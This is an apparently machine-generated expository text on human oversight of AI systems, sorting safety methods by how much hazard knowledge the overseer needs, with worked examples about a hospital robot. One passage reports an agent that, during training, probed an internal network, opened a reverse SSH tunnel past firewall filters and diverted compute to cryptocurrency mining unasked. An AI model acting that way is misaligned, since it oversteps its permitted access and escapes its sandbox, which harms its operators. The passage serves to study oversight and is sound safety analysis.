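# Oversight methods sorted by how much the overseer must know about the hazards

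## Overseers, hazards and how AI systems are trained

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it threatens to cause harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervening, and adds that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Oversight methods differ most in how the need for action is recognised. They range from requiring designers to list every danger before the system starts to relying on a general rule of caution instead.

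The overseer is the person or group who supervises the AI system. The term also covers any model that imitates their judgements, since such a model inherits their blind spots along with their knowledge.

### Learning by trial and error

Much of the research on oversight comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which designers express what they want as a numerical score and leave the system to find behaviour that earns it. The standard description of the task is the Markov decision process, which Ding (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* as five objects: S, A, P, R and γ.

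Take a robot that carries boxes to a loading bay. S is the set of states, each of them a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, how fast it moves, who is nearby. A is the set of actions, such as driving forward, turning or stopping. P holds the transition probabilities, meaning the chance of each next state given the present state and the action; driving forward on a wet floor may carry the robot one metre or two. R is the reward, a number that arrives after each step, say 1 for a delivered box and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state, and learning consists of changing the policy to raise the expected value of

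r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a box that arrives ten steps later than another is worth about 0.35 as much.

None of the five objects identifies dangers. If the robot is rewarded only for boxes, the only penalty for running over someone's foot is a delay of a few seconds. Designers can subtract points for collisions or set separate limits on harm, but in both cases someone must first have thought of collisions.

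Even if a robot is penalised for harmful actions, it still has to find out which actions bring the penalty. A model-free agent learns the value of actions directly from the rewards that follow them and cannot predict consequences, so at the start it has no reason to rate a harmful action below a harmless one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that, without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. The agent also has to try unfamiliar actions to find better behaviour than it already has. Common exploration rules choose some actions at random or assume the best about untried ones. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), these rules make no attempt to avoid danger. They don't favour safer ways of learning the same thing.

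In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) use the term "safe exploration problem" for training an agent in an environment with unsafe states. In the hardest version, the agent does not know how its environment works or where the unsafe states are, and it can learn about those states only from human feedback.

An agent may need more than one bad experience to learn to avoid a hazard. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Pong and declared one zone near the bottom of the screen catastrophic. A person first blocked every move into the zone, and then the blocking was replaced with a penalty larger than anything the agent could win in a game. The rate of violations settled at a low level above zero, because the agent kept forgetting how bad the zone was and had to re-enter it to relearn. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement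 Learning* (2026), an unprotected agent on a grid with lava similarly reached a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training.

Much of the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption and studied agents that explore enough to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. They proved that, because such an agent has to keep trying everything, any given event either happens eventually or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated. An agent therefore cannot explore its way to full knowledge of a dangerous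 world and come through intact. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. It also concerns infinite time and a standard of exploration far beyond that of practical systems, so it doesn't predict an accident rate for a real robot.

### Human feedback and language models

Most goals are harder to score than counting boxes. When designers cannot write the reward by hand, they can train a reward model. People judge samples of behaviour, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning uses the predictions as the reward. In Leike and Reddy's method, a person gives a number to each step of a sequence. With language models, people more often compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers then fit the model's scores, r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A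 scores two points higher than B, that probability is about 88%.

Feedback does not solve the safe exploration problem. If people judge only what the agent has actually done, the agent must enter an unsafe state before anyone can mark it as unsafe. But an agent that stays out of danger during training may not learn to avoid it later. Leike and Reddy demonstrated this with simulated users and a simple navigation task. In training, the agent started in one corner of a square, found the goal and had no reason to go on to a trap near the opposite corner, so reward models built in the older way contained no penalty for the trap. When agents using these models started from that opposite corner in the test, they crashed in roughly 70 to 90% of runs.

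Language models usually go through reinforcement learning late in their development, according to the order described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers first collect and filter data, then pre-train a model on enormous quantities of it, which gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't prepare it for a particular task. Post-training may then include further training on chosen examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code works, instead of a person's opinion. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward usually comes at the end. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. If that software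 gives the model memory, a browser and the use of a computer, and lets it work towards a goal in many steps, the result is an AI agent.

More can go wrong when an agent's actions are commands on real machines. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a language-model agent called ROME, describes an incident during training in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's own servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations came back across several runs, and engineers who compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs found that the agent had issued the commands. In one case it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside machine reach into the network despite the filters on incoming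 traffic. It had also diverted processors from training to mining. No prompt had asked for any of this, the tasks did not require it, and the team had not anticipated it.

### Where a person can step in

People can intervene at four points. Before training, they choose the data, write the reward, list what the system must not do and build the sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. During training, they can label behaviour, block individual actions or stop the run. At run time, they can approve or refuse an action, take over, or rely on a safety filter, a component that replaces actions it judges unsafe. Afterwards, they can read the logs, investigate the model and retrain it. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time from systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-generated report provides real-time oversight, and the correction comes in time for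 that patient. A designer who notices the tool's accuracy drifting over many patients and retrains it provides systemic oversight, which comes too late to correct that patient's report.

The ROME team used several of these points. Its sandbox, set up beforehand, failed to contain the agent. The firewall raised an alert during training, and the team later found the explanation in the logs. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant cue be available and that the overseer notice it and read it correctly. The ROME team noticed the cue at once but at first read it as an ordinary security incident, because they had no reason to suspect the agent. Afterwards they sorted the incidents into categories, built tasks containing similar temptations, and produced examples of safe conduct for further training. They then knew to look for these hazards in later runs.

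### Hazards, known and new

A hazard is a state, action or behaviour of the system that would cause harm the overseer would not accept. The hazard set contains every hazard in a given setting, whether or not anyone knows of it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea mathematically, treating the unsafe states as a true but unknown subset of all states.

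Other definitions tie danger more closely to what people have said about it. Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) records a definition in which people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches the unsafe ones. This is convenient for experiments because it makes safety countable, but an agent can score perfectly while doing harm that nobody thought to label. The "would" in the definition of a hazard covers such harm. The mining was a hazard before the firewall detected anything, because the team objected as soon as they understood it. What counts as a hazard still depends partly on who is judging, since people differ in what they accept. For example, Feldman and colleagues mention that people differ in how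 fast they will tolerate a drone flying near them.

A new hazard is one that the overseer has not listed, has not encountered and was not trained to expect. Whether a hazard is new therefore depends on the overseer.

A situation that is new to the machine is different from a hazard that is new to people. ROME's tunnel was a new hazard to the people, but the agent opened it while working on its routine training tasks, so a device that compared those tasks with the training data would probably not have flagged them. Conversely, a delivery robot that has practised only by day performs worse at night, even though darkness is familiar to its owners. Many things that are new to a machine, such as a freshly painted wall, are harmless.

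The other is rarity. A child running out between parked cars rarely appears in driving records, but driving instructors warn about it. Engineers who know of a rare hazard can stage it, simulate it or search old recordings for it, and more examples of it will help. When a hazard is new, they do not know what to search for.

### Unfamiliar inputs and calibrated alarms

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a model was trained. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes covariate shift, where the appearance of things changes but the categories stay the same, from semantic shift, where a new category appears. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the first with familiar objects at night and the second with a bicycle that the system has no concept of. Detectors try to flag such inputs,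 typically by measuring how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of its training examples, or how unsure the network is of its answer. Both measures are proxies for whether the input is unlike the training data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a strange input can produce ordinary internal features, in which case these detectors miss it however well they are tuned. These detectors also do not measure harm.

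A detector returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets that threshold from held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure: score n ordinary cases, sort the scores from low to high, choose a tolerable false alarm rate α, and take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose nine harmless runs of the box-carrying robot give strangeness scores of 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.57, and the overseer accepts false alarms in 20% of harmless runs. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.42. A tenth harmless run is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and only the top two are above 0.42, so it has a 20%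 chance of setting off the alarm. Nine runs are too few for a 5% rate, because the formula gives position 10 and there are only nine scores. The convention in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) is to set the threshold to infinity in that case, which means the alarm never sounds.

The argument requires the ten runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. It holds for any score. Even a score of pure noise would keep false alarms to 20%, but its alarms would be worthless, so an overseer cannot use the guarantee to work out how many real dangers the detector will catch.

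Calibrating a warning system on dangerous examples limits how often it misses a danger. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tune warning systems to a chosen miss rate ε with as few as 1/ε examples. Feldman and colleagues have a person watch a robot and stop each run at the moment it becomes unsafe. Their system stores those moments and later warns when the robot comes within a calibrated distance of one of them. With N stored moments, the lowest miss rate it can enforce is 1/(N + 1), which is just under 4% for 25 moments.

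The 4% figure is an average over future failures of the kind the person flagged. Angelopoulos and Bates caution that an average guarantee can hold while every error falls in a single group, so the 4% may consist entirely of one hazard that the system misses every time. Dangers the person does not recognise are not counted. If the robot moves to a building with different dangers, exchangeability fails and the figure no longer applies. Angelopoulos and Bates describe corrections that reweight the old scores to fit the new conditions, but these require at least a rough idea of how the conditions have changed, which the overseer does not have for a new hazard.

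## Kinds of hazard knowledge and how failure on new hazards is measured

The calibrated warning system of Feldman and colleagues works only for dangers that a watching person recognises. Some other methods need a written list of hazards, and others need only staff who behave safely. These requirements largely determine how well a method handles a new hazard, so hazard knowledge is a useful basis for sorting oversight methods.

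### Four hazards in a hospital

A robot carries medicines and linen around a hospital. Its designers have written down that it must keep away from stairs. Nobody has listed loose oxygen hoses, but any nurse who sees one lying across a corridor knows that the robot could pull it away from a patient. The porters never push steel trolleys into the MRI room, where the magnet could drag the trolleys into the scanner. Most porters follow this practice as part of the job and have never asked why. Nobody has thought about the bacteria that the robot's wheels carry from one ward to the next.

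An overseer has full knowledge if they can list every hazard. The designers can then forbid everything on the list, and the only remaining problem is making the robot obey. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, hard-coding prohibitions works well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. Its example is a robot helicopter that stops following its learned policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. The hospital's designers have partial knowledge because they have listed only one of the four hazards.

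Partial knowledge also includes hazards that people can recognize when they see them but could not have listed in advance. A nurse watching through the robot's camera would stop it at the hose, even if hoses had not come to mind when the designers asked for suggestions. This works only if someone is watching and can see the danger before it does harm, so it would not work for bacteria, which are not visible on camera.

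The porters have a different kind of knowledge. If the robot learns its routes by copying them, it will stay out of the MRI room without anyone having to understand magnets. But the robot doesn't learn the reasons for the routes. If a burst pipe closes the usual corridor, it has no route to copy, and the shortest way round may lead past the scanner. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) raises how an agent should act in a state that no demonstration covers as an open question for all learning from demonstrations. Copying also passes on the porters' mistakes, including any they make with their own wheeled trolleys.

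Some people could judge a hazard correctly with help. An infection-control nurse would find nothing wrong in a video of the robot at work, but may well suspect that its wheels are spreading infection after seeing its rounds alongside the dates of infections on each ward. However, whoever prepares this help has little reason to include the infection dates if they have never connected the robot with infection.

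An overseer with no hazard knowledge can still use a general rule of caution, such as stopping in unfamiliar surroundings or avoiding irreversible changes. These rules don't require anyone to name a hazard, though they may contain hidden assumptions about where danger lies. A robot that stops whenever its camera image is unlike its training images might stop for the hose, and would probably stop at the door of a scanner room it had never seen. But it would keep driving through familiar wards with contaminated wheels.

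A complete list would catch all four hazards. The table shows what the other arrangements would catch.

| What the method relies on | Stairs | Oxygen hose | MRI room | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' list | Yes | No | No | No |
| A nurse who watches | Yes | Yes | If the nurse knows about the magnet | No |
| The porters' habits | Yes | If the porters stepped round hoses while the robot was learning | Yes | No |
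| An overseer with help | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the help includes infection records |
| A rule to stop in unfamiliar surroundings | If the robot has not seen stairs before | If the hose looks unusual | On the first visit | No |

The answers depend on the person. A radiographer could explain the magnet and would put the MRI room on the list at once. An engineer watching the camera from another city might mistake the hose for a harmless cable. The nurses' knowledge of hoses gives no protection if the robot has only the designers' list.

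### What earlier classifications sort by

García and Fernández sort safe reinforcement learning methods by where safety enters the learning process. Some methods change what the agent tries to maximise. They may replace the average outcome with the worst possible one, penalise variability, or limit other quantities. The rest keep the same goal and change how the agent explores, using initial knowledge, demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk.

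This division does not sort methods by how much hazard knowledge they need. An example that García and Fernández take from Geibel and Wysotzki suggests that even maximising the worst outcome requires some knowledge of hazards. An agent moves about a grid that contains two goals and some dangerous squares. Each move goes astray with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earns one point, and entering a dangerous square ends the run without any penalty. The worst possible score is the same whatever the agent does, so maximising it gives no reason to avoid the dangerous squares. Penalising variability does not help either, because the score of a policy that heads straight for danger varies no more than that of a policy that heads straight for a goal. Both criteria fail because they use only the reward, which does not reflect the danger.

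The survey also records what each method treats as a risk, which comes closer to sorting by knowledge. The entries include error states, unknown states and, for several methods, "human", meaning that a person decides what is dangerous. García and Fernández divide the methods with a teacher into those in which the agent asks for help and those in which the teacher steps in unprompted. An agent that asks must have some way to detect that it is in trouble. If the teacher has to notice the danger instead, someone must watch constantly, which García and Fernández say may take too much time or money.

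The later review by Gu and colleagues mainly divides methods by whether they use a model of the environment to predict what actions will do. For robots, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put more weight on the strength of the safety promise. They express each safety requirement as a function c that must not rise above zero. For the stairs, one could write

c = 0.5 − d

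where d is the robot's distance from the top step in metres, so that c stays at or below zero as long as the robot keeps at least half a metre away. At the strongest level, the method guarantees c ≤ 0 at all times. At the middle level, it guarantees this with at least a stated probability, Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. At the weakest, it only encourages compliance, for instance by charging a penalty for violations.

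Brunke and colleagues argue that how well safety can be guaranteed inevitably depends on what is known beforehand. Much of the knowledge they discuss concerns how the robot moves, such as how an unknown load affects it. They also allow for partly unknown constraints, and write each as a known part plus a part the robot must learn from data. The robot can learn that part only if the data contain some sign of the harm, so the hospital robot could have the strongest guarantee for stairs but no constraint for bacteria.

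Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) come closest to a sorting by knowledge, in their discussion of earlier work in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. They group methods for safe exploration by what each one takes for granted:

- Some methods assume that all unsafe states are known in advance, which is full knowledge.
- Others need a constraint function, a piece of code that computes whether the agent has broken a limit. It covers whatever its author thought of.
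- Some start from a baseline policy that is already safe. The porters' routes would do.
- Some use a separate system to decide whether an action is safe, in which case the hazard knowledge is that of whoever built the system.
- Some assume that the state space is reasonably smooth, roughly that a small step from a safe situation leads to one that is safe or nearly so. This is plausible for a robot that gradually speeds up in an empty corridor. At the top of the stairs, a few centimetres make the difference between safety and a fall.

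Their own method, tested with paid contractors in a simulated 3D world, assumes only that a person can recognise when behaviour is unsafe or becoming unsafe. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* by Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) finds a similar assumption throughout robot learning. They write that current algorithms rely on people for their training signals and "assume that humans understand the dangers". Their classification ranks environments from trusted to unknown by how much information is available about them and how stable they are. A fully mapped, unchanging hospital could therefore count as a trusted environment even if the robot were spreading infection through it.

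*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional safety monitors work well when experts can identify the hazards and express them formally. It sorts newer monitors, built for machine-learning components, by whether they compare the current situation with the written operating conditions, the training data, or the range of inputs that the model handles acceptably.

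Written operating conditions are in effect a list of what is allowed. For the hospital robot, they might be dry floors, indoor light and the ground floor to the third. Such a list can stop the robot in an unforeseen situation, such as a flooded corridor, because the flood breaks one of the conditions. The robot must then have a safe way to respond. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that the requirements for self-driving vehicles should include an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces them out of their operating conditions at short notice. The list doesn't help against hazards that occur within the conditions, such as the bacteria travelling across dry, well-lit floors.

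### The known and unknown scenarios of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car industry standard that deals explicitly with hazards nobody has found yet. It covers harm that vehicles can cause when nothing is broken, because the specification has a gap or the technology is not good enough. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway.

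The standard assigns each relevant driving scenario to one of four areas, according to whether it is known and whether it is hazardous. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and change the vehicle until the risk is acceptable. For the unknown hazardous scenarios, developers must show through statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, but they are not expected to find every such scenario. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the aim as reducing such situations "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort".

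In this grid, the stairs are known and hazardous, and the bacteria are unknown and hazardous. The hose and the MRI room are harder to place, because nurses would recognise the hose as a hazard and porters avoid the MRI room, but the designers' files mention neither. A manufacturer working from those files would count both as unknown and might run expensive tests to find them when it could have asked the staff. Because the grid has only one boundary between known and unknown, it can't show whether a hazard is merely undocumented or one that nobody knows about.

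The boundary between known and unknown hazards also changes over time. ISO notes that a shortcoming may be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life, and the 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles after their release. If the hospital eventually traces an outbreak to the robot's wheels, bacteria will go on the list of hazards.

Before release, developers look for unknown scenarios mainly by testing. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. (SOTIF is the standard's abbreviation for "safety of the intended functionality".) They define scenario generation as filling in a template. In one of their templates, a car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h, and the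 generator picks exact speeds. This can reveal that a particular combination is dangerous, but it cannot add anything that the template leaves out. Similarly, a simulator of the hospital could run through a million combinations of corridor width, load and speed and never show contaminated wheels, unless somebody had thought to model bacteria.

### Counting misses

To compare methods, one needs to count what gets past them. Let N be the number of hazardous encounters, meaning occasions on which the robot would cause unacceptable harm if nothing stopped it. Coverage, c, is now the share of those encounters that fall under what the overseer already knows. The method catches a share r_known of the encounters with known hazards and a share r_new of those with new hazards. There are Nc encounters of the known sort and N(1 − c) of the new sort, so

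missed = N[c(1 − r_known) + (1 − c)(1 − r_new)]

Suppose the hospital robot has 1,000 hazardous encounters in a year: 600 with stairs, 250 with hoses, 50 with the MRI room and 100 in which it carries bacteria into a ward. If the hospital combines the designers' list, a watching nurse and the porters' routes, only the bacteria are a new hazard, so c = 0.9. Let r_known be 0.99 and r_new be 0.1. The robot then causes harm in 9 encounters with known hazards and 90 with new ones, for a total of 99.

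If the engineers improved r_known to 0.999, misses on known hazards would fall from 9 to about 1, but total misses would fall only to about 91. Doubling r_new to 0.2 instead would leave 89. If the hospital instead identified half of the new hazards, raising c to 0.95, there would be about 55 misses at the original catch rates. With the designers' list alone, c would be 0.6 and the robot would cause harm 366 times.

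With these catch rates, new hazards account for most of the misses when coverage is below about 98.9%. Above that, most misses come from known hazards, and better enforcement of the list is the more urgent job. Coverage may well be that high for a robot arm in a fenced cell, but probably not for a robot that moves around a hospital.

The formula counts every encounter equally, even though one outbreak on a cancer ward could do more damage than a year of dislodged hoses. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the four areas of the ISO grid likewise represent numbers of scenarios and not their risk, which also depends on how probable and severe the harm is. To estimate harm instead of misses, one would multiply each missed encounter by its severity. The single figure for r_new can also hide a hazard that gets through every time, as can the average guarantee of a calibrated alarm.

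### False alarms and silent failures

A catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a robot that never moves has no misses. Suppose the hospital robot also makes 100,000 harmless movements in the year and the method blocks 2% of them. The method then raises 2,000 false alarms in addition to the 901 encounters it correctly stopped, so a nurse responding to an alarm will find nothing wrong about seven times in ten.

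*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) scores safety and task progress separately within one framework. Safety gain is the average rise in the safety score when engineers add a monitor. Residual hazard is the gap in safety score between the monitored system and one with perfect perception. Availability cost is the average loss in the task score. If the safety score is 0.80 without the monitor, 0.92 with it and 1.00 with perfect perception, the safety gain is 0.12 and the residual hazard is 0.08. If the task score for deliveries drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the availability cost is 0.10. Safety gain can be negative because false alarms may themselves be dangerous, for example when one makes a robot stop suddenly in front of a resuscitation team.

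Researchers can obtain such figures by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. They then identify where the monitor prevented critical misbehaviour and where it intervened unnecessarily, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes.

However, the figures have the same limits as the safety score, which Guerin and colleagues derive from a safety analysis in which people must identify the threats. If the analysis leaves out bacteria, a robot with contaminated wheels gets the maximum safety score and a residual hazard of zero. Guerin and colleagues also rely on a labelled test set that represents real operating conditions, and they acknowledge that this claim would need strong justification in practice. A good result on such a test is mostly evidence about r_known.

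Misses also differ in whether anyone can tell that something went wrong. In a silent failure, the method lets harm through without signaling any uncertainty. If a monitor allows the robot past the hose but logs a 40% chance of an obstacle, it has failed, but not silently, because a technician can find the problem in the log. The monitors that Guerin and colleagues study either raise an alert or do nothing, so every miss is silent unless the engineers record something more. A silent miss involving stairs still ends in an accident that people can notice, but one involving bacteria doesn't cause a crash that would reveal it.

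This matters for the statistical testing that ISO 21448 relies on. If the robot runs for 3,000 hours without a recorded accident, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one accident per 1,000 hours, because at that rate the chance of such a clean record would be e^−3, or about 5%. The calculation assumes a constant accident rate but needs no list of hazards, which makes it useful for unknown ones. However, someone must recognise an accident when it happens, so patients who fall ill days after the robot's visit would not appear in the count.

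Coverage is even harder to measure, because the total includes hazards that nobody knows about. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how large the set of hazardous scenarios is. The hospital could estimate its past coverage by counting how many of its past incidents involved a hazard that was on the list at the time, but the estimate would only cover harm that somebody noticed and traced to its cause.

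Researchers can measure r_new more directly by hiding a hazard. They could remove stairs from the robot's list and training images without telling its supervisors, then count how often it stops at the top step. The hazard is then new to the method and missing from the supervisors' instructions, but the supervisors already know about stairs, and the researchers had to think of stairs to hide them. Such an experiment is therefore likely to overestimate how well the method would do against something like the bacteria.

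## Methods that need the full hazard set

Engineers have several ways to make a robot avoid a list of hazards. Some limit how often the robot runs into a listed hazard. Others identify which actions could lead to one and block them in advance. All of these methods treat anything not on the list as safe.

### Limits on expected cost

The constrained Markov decision process adds costs and limits to the ordinary kind. Gu and colleagues write the task as

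maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of the i-th cost, and bᵢ is the limit on that cost. Each hazard needs a cost. For the hospital robot, the designers might assign a cost of one unit for every second the robot spends within half a metre of the stairs. They could also limit the average cost per step, or require that the total stay within the limit with at least a stated probability.

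A common way to solve the problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on the cost. With a single cost C and limit d, Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ in proportion to C(π) − d, so λ rises while the robot exceeds the limit d and falls while the robot stays below it.

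Suppose the route past the stairs earns 10 points per delivery and counts 4 units toward a limit, which is an average of 1 unit per delivery. The long way round earns 7 points and counts nothing toward the limit. The routes are equally attractive when 10 − 4λ = 7, so λ settles around 0.75. Under the best policy, the robot still goes past the stairs on a quarter of deliveries, which reaches the limit exactly and earns 7.75 points on average.

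We can add a third route through a ward where oxygen hoses lie on the floor. It earns 9 points and has no listed cost. Without a constraint, the robot would always go past the stairs. With the limit on stairs, the best policy sends it through the ward on three deliveries out of four. The constraint has moved most deliveries from a hazard the designers listed to one they missed, and the training log shows a cost of exactly 1, as required.

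### Known limits and learned limits

Yifru and Baheri measured how much it helps to know the constraints. Their simulated agents had to circle quickly between two boundaries, reach goals among eight hazard zones, or run as a two-dimensional "half-cheetah" under a speed limit. The table gives the average number of violations per episode at the end of training.

| Task | No constraints | Learned constraints | Known constraints |
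|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 390.3 | 8.39 | 1.41 |
| Goals among hazards | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 957.6 | 0.62 | 1.67 |

Using known constraints removed at least 90% of violations in every task, but it also reduced the reward by about half in the circle task and three quarters for the half-cheetah. Some violations remained even though the cost limit was zero. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes violations but does not block any action.

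To learn the constraints, the algorithm started with ten safe runs, ten unsafe runs and a template, which is a logical formula with blanks. In the circle task, the template required the agent's horizontal position to stay between two numbers, which were left blank. The algorithm looked for the numbers that best separated safe from unsafe runs, trained a policy under the resulting constraint and submitted 50 new runs for labelling. It repeated this until 90% of the new runs were safe, or 75% in the task with eight zones. That took an average of 9 rounds for the circle, 17 for the zones and 6 for the half-cheetah, or roughly 450, 850 and 300 extra labels.

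Yifru and Baheri's conclusion that learned constraints perform much like known ones fits the half-cheetah but not the task with eight zones, where the agent with learned constraints committed five times as many violations as the agent with known ones. The algorithm had to find 16 coordinates in that task, and it placed the centre of one zone about 0.6 units from its true position, which is more than the zones' radius of 0.4.

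The template already contains much of the hazard knowledge. In the task with eight zones, it specified the number of zones, their size and that danger depends on position. Like the generators of driving scenarios, the algorithm can only fill in what the template leaves open. Labelling the runs also requires knowledge of the hazards. In the experiments, a program labelled each run by applying the true constraint, so the results do not show what happens when a human labeller overlooks a hazard.

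### Shielding

A shield blocks unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one from a written specification and a rough model of the environment. Their example is a controller that learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear.

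They write these requirements in temporal logic, where G means "always" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The third condition means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps. The fourth is the same for opening.

An algorithm then combines the specification and the model into a game with 602 states. At each turn, the environment chooses how the water level changes, within the model's limits, and the controller chooses the valve position. The controller loses if it ever breaks the specification. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing no matter what the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. For example, it prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds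 more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve may admit 6 litres before it can close again, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to the forbidden 100.

The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. If it replaces actions, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

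Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the specification, even early in training, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the agent might then break the specification no matter what it did next.

The second proof's guarantee is useful when the specification is complete, but it also means that the shield will not intervene to prevent a hazard the specification omits. For example, the tank's specification contains no condition on temperature. If the cheapest way of filling the tank leaves the water lukewarm and legionella bacteria grow in it, the shield will permit every step.

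An error in the model is easier to notice than a hazard missing from the specification, because the error can produce observations that contradict the model and the missing hazard does not. For example, if a broken valve lets in five litres a second, the tank may fill sooner than the model allows, and engineers can program an alarm to go off when that happens.

Newer work reduces how much designers must know about the environment, though they still have to define what counts as unsafe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns a range of plausible transition probabilities from data and computes a shield that is, with high confidence, safe in the true environment. As the learned model improves, the shield allows more high-reward behaviour.

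### Barrier functions and reachability

For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In a common step-by-step version, the safety filter accepts an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(present state)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Take h = d − 0.5 for the stairs, with d the distance in metres, and κ = 0.2. At 2.5 metres h is 2, so it must still be at least 1.6 after the next step, and the robot may approach by at most 0.4 metres. The allowance shrinks with every step towards the stairs, and h never reaches zero. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter usually substitutes the nearest action that satisfies the inequality.

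A heavy robot cannot stop at once, so a usable h must also account for speed. Otherwise the robot could reach a state in which no available action satisfies the inequality. The function also measures only the danger it was designed for, so h goes up as the robot drives away from the stairs, even if it is driving over an oxygen hose.

Reachability analysis calculates which states are already too late. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) start from a function ℓ that is negative in the failure states and define

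V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

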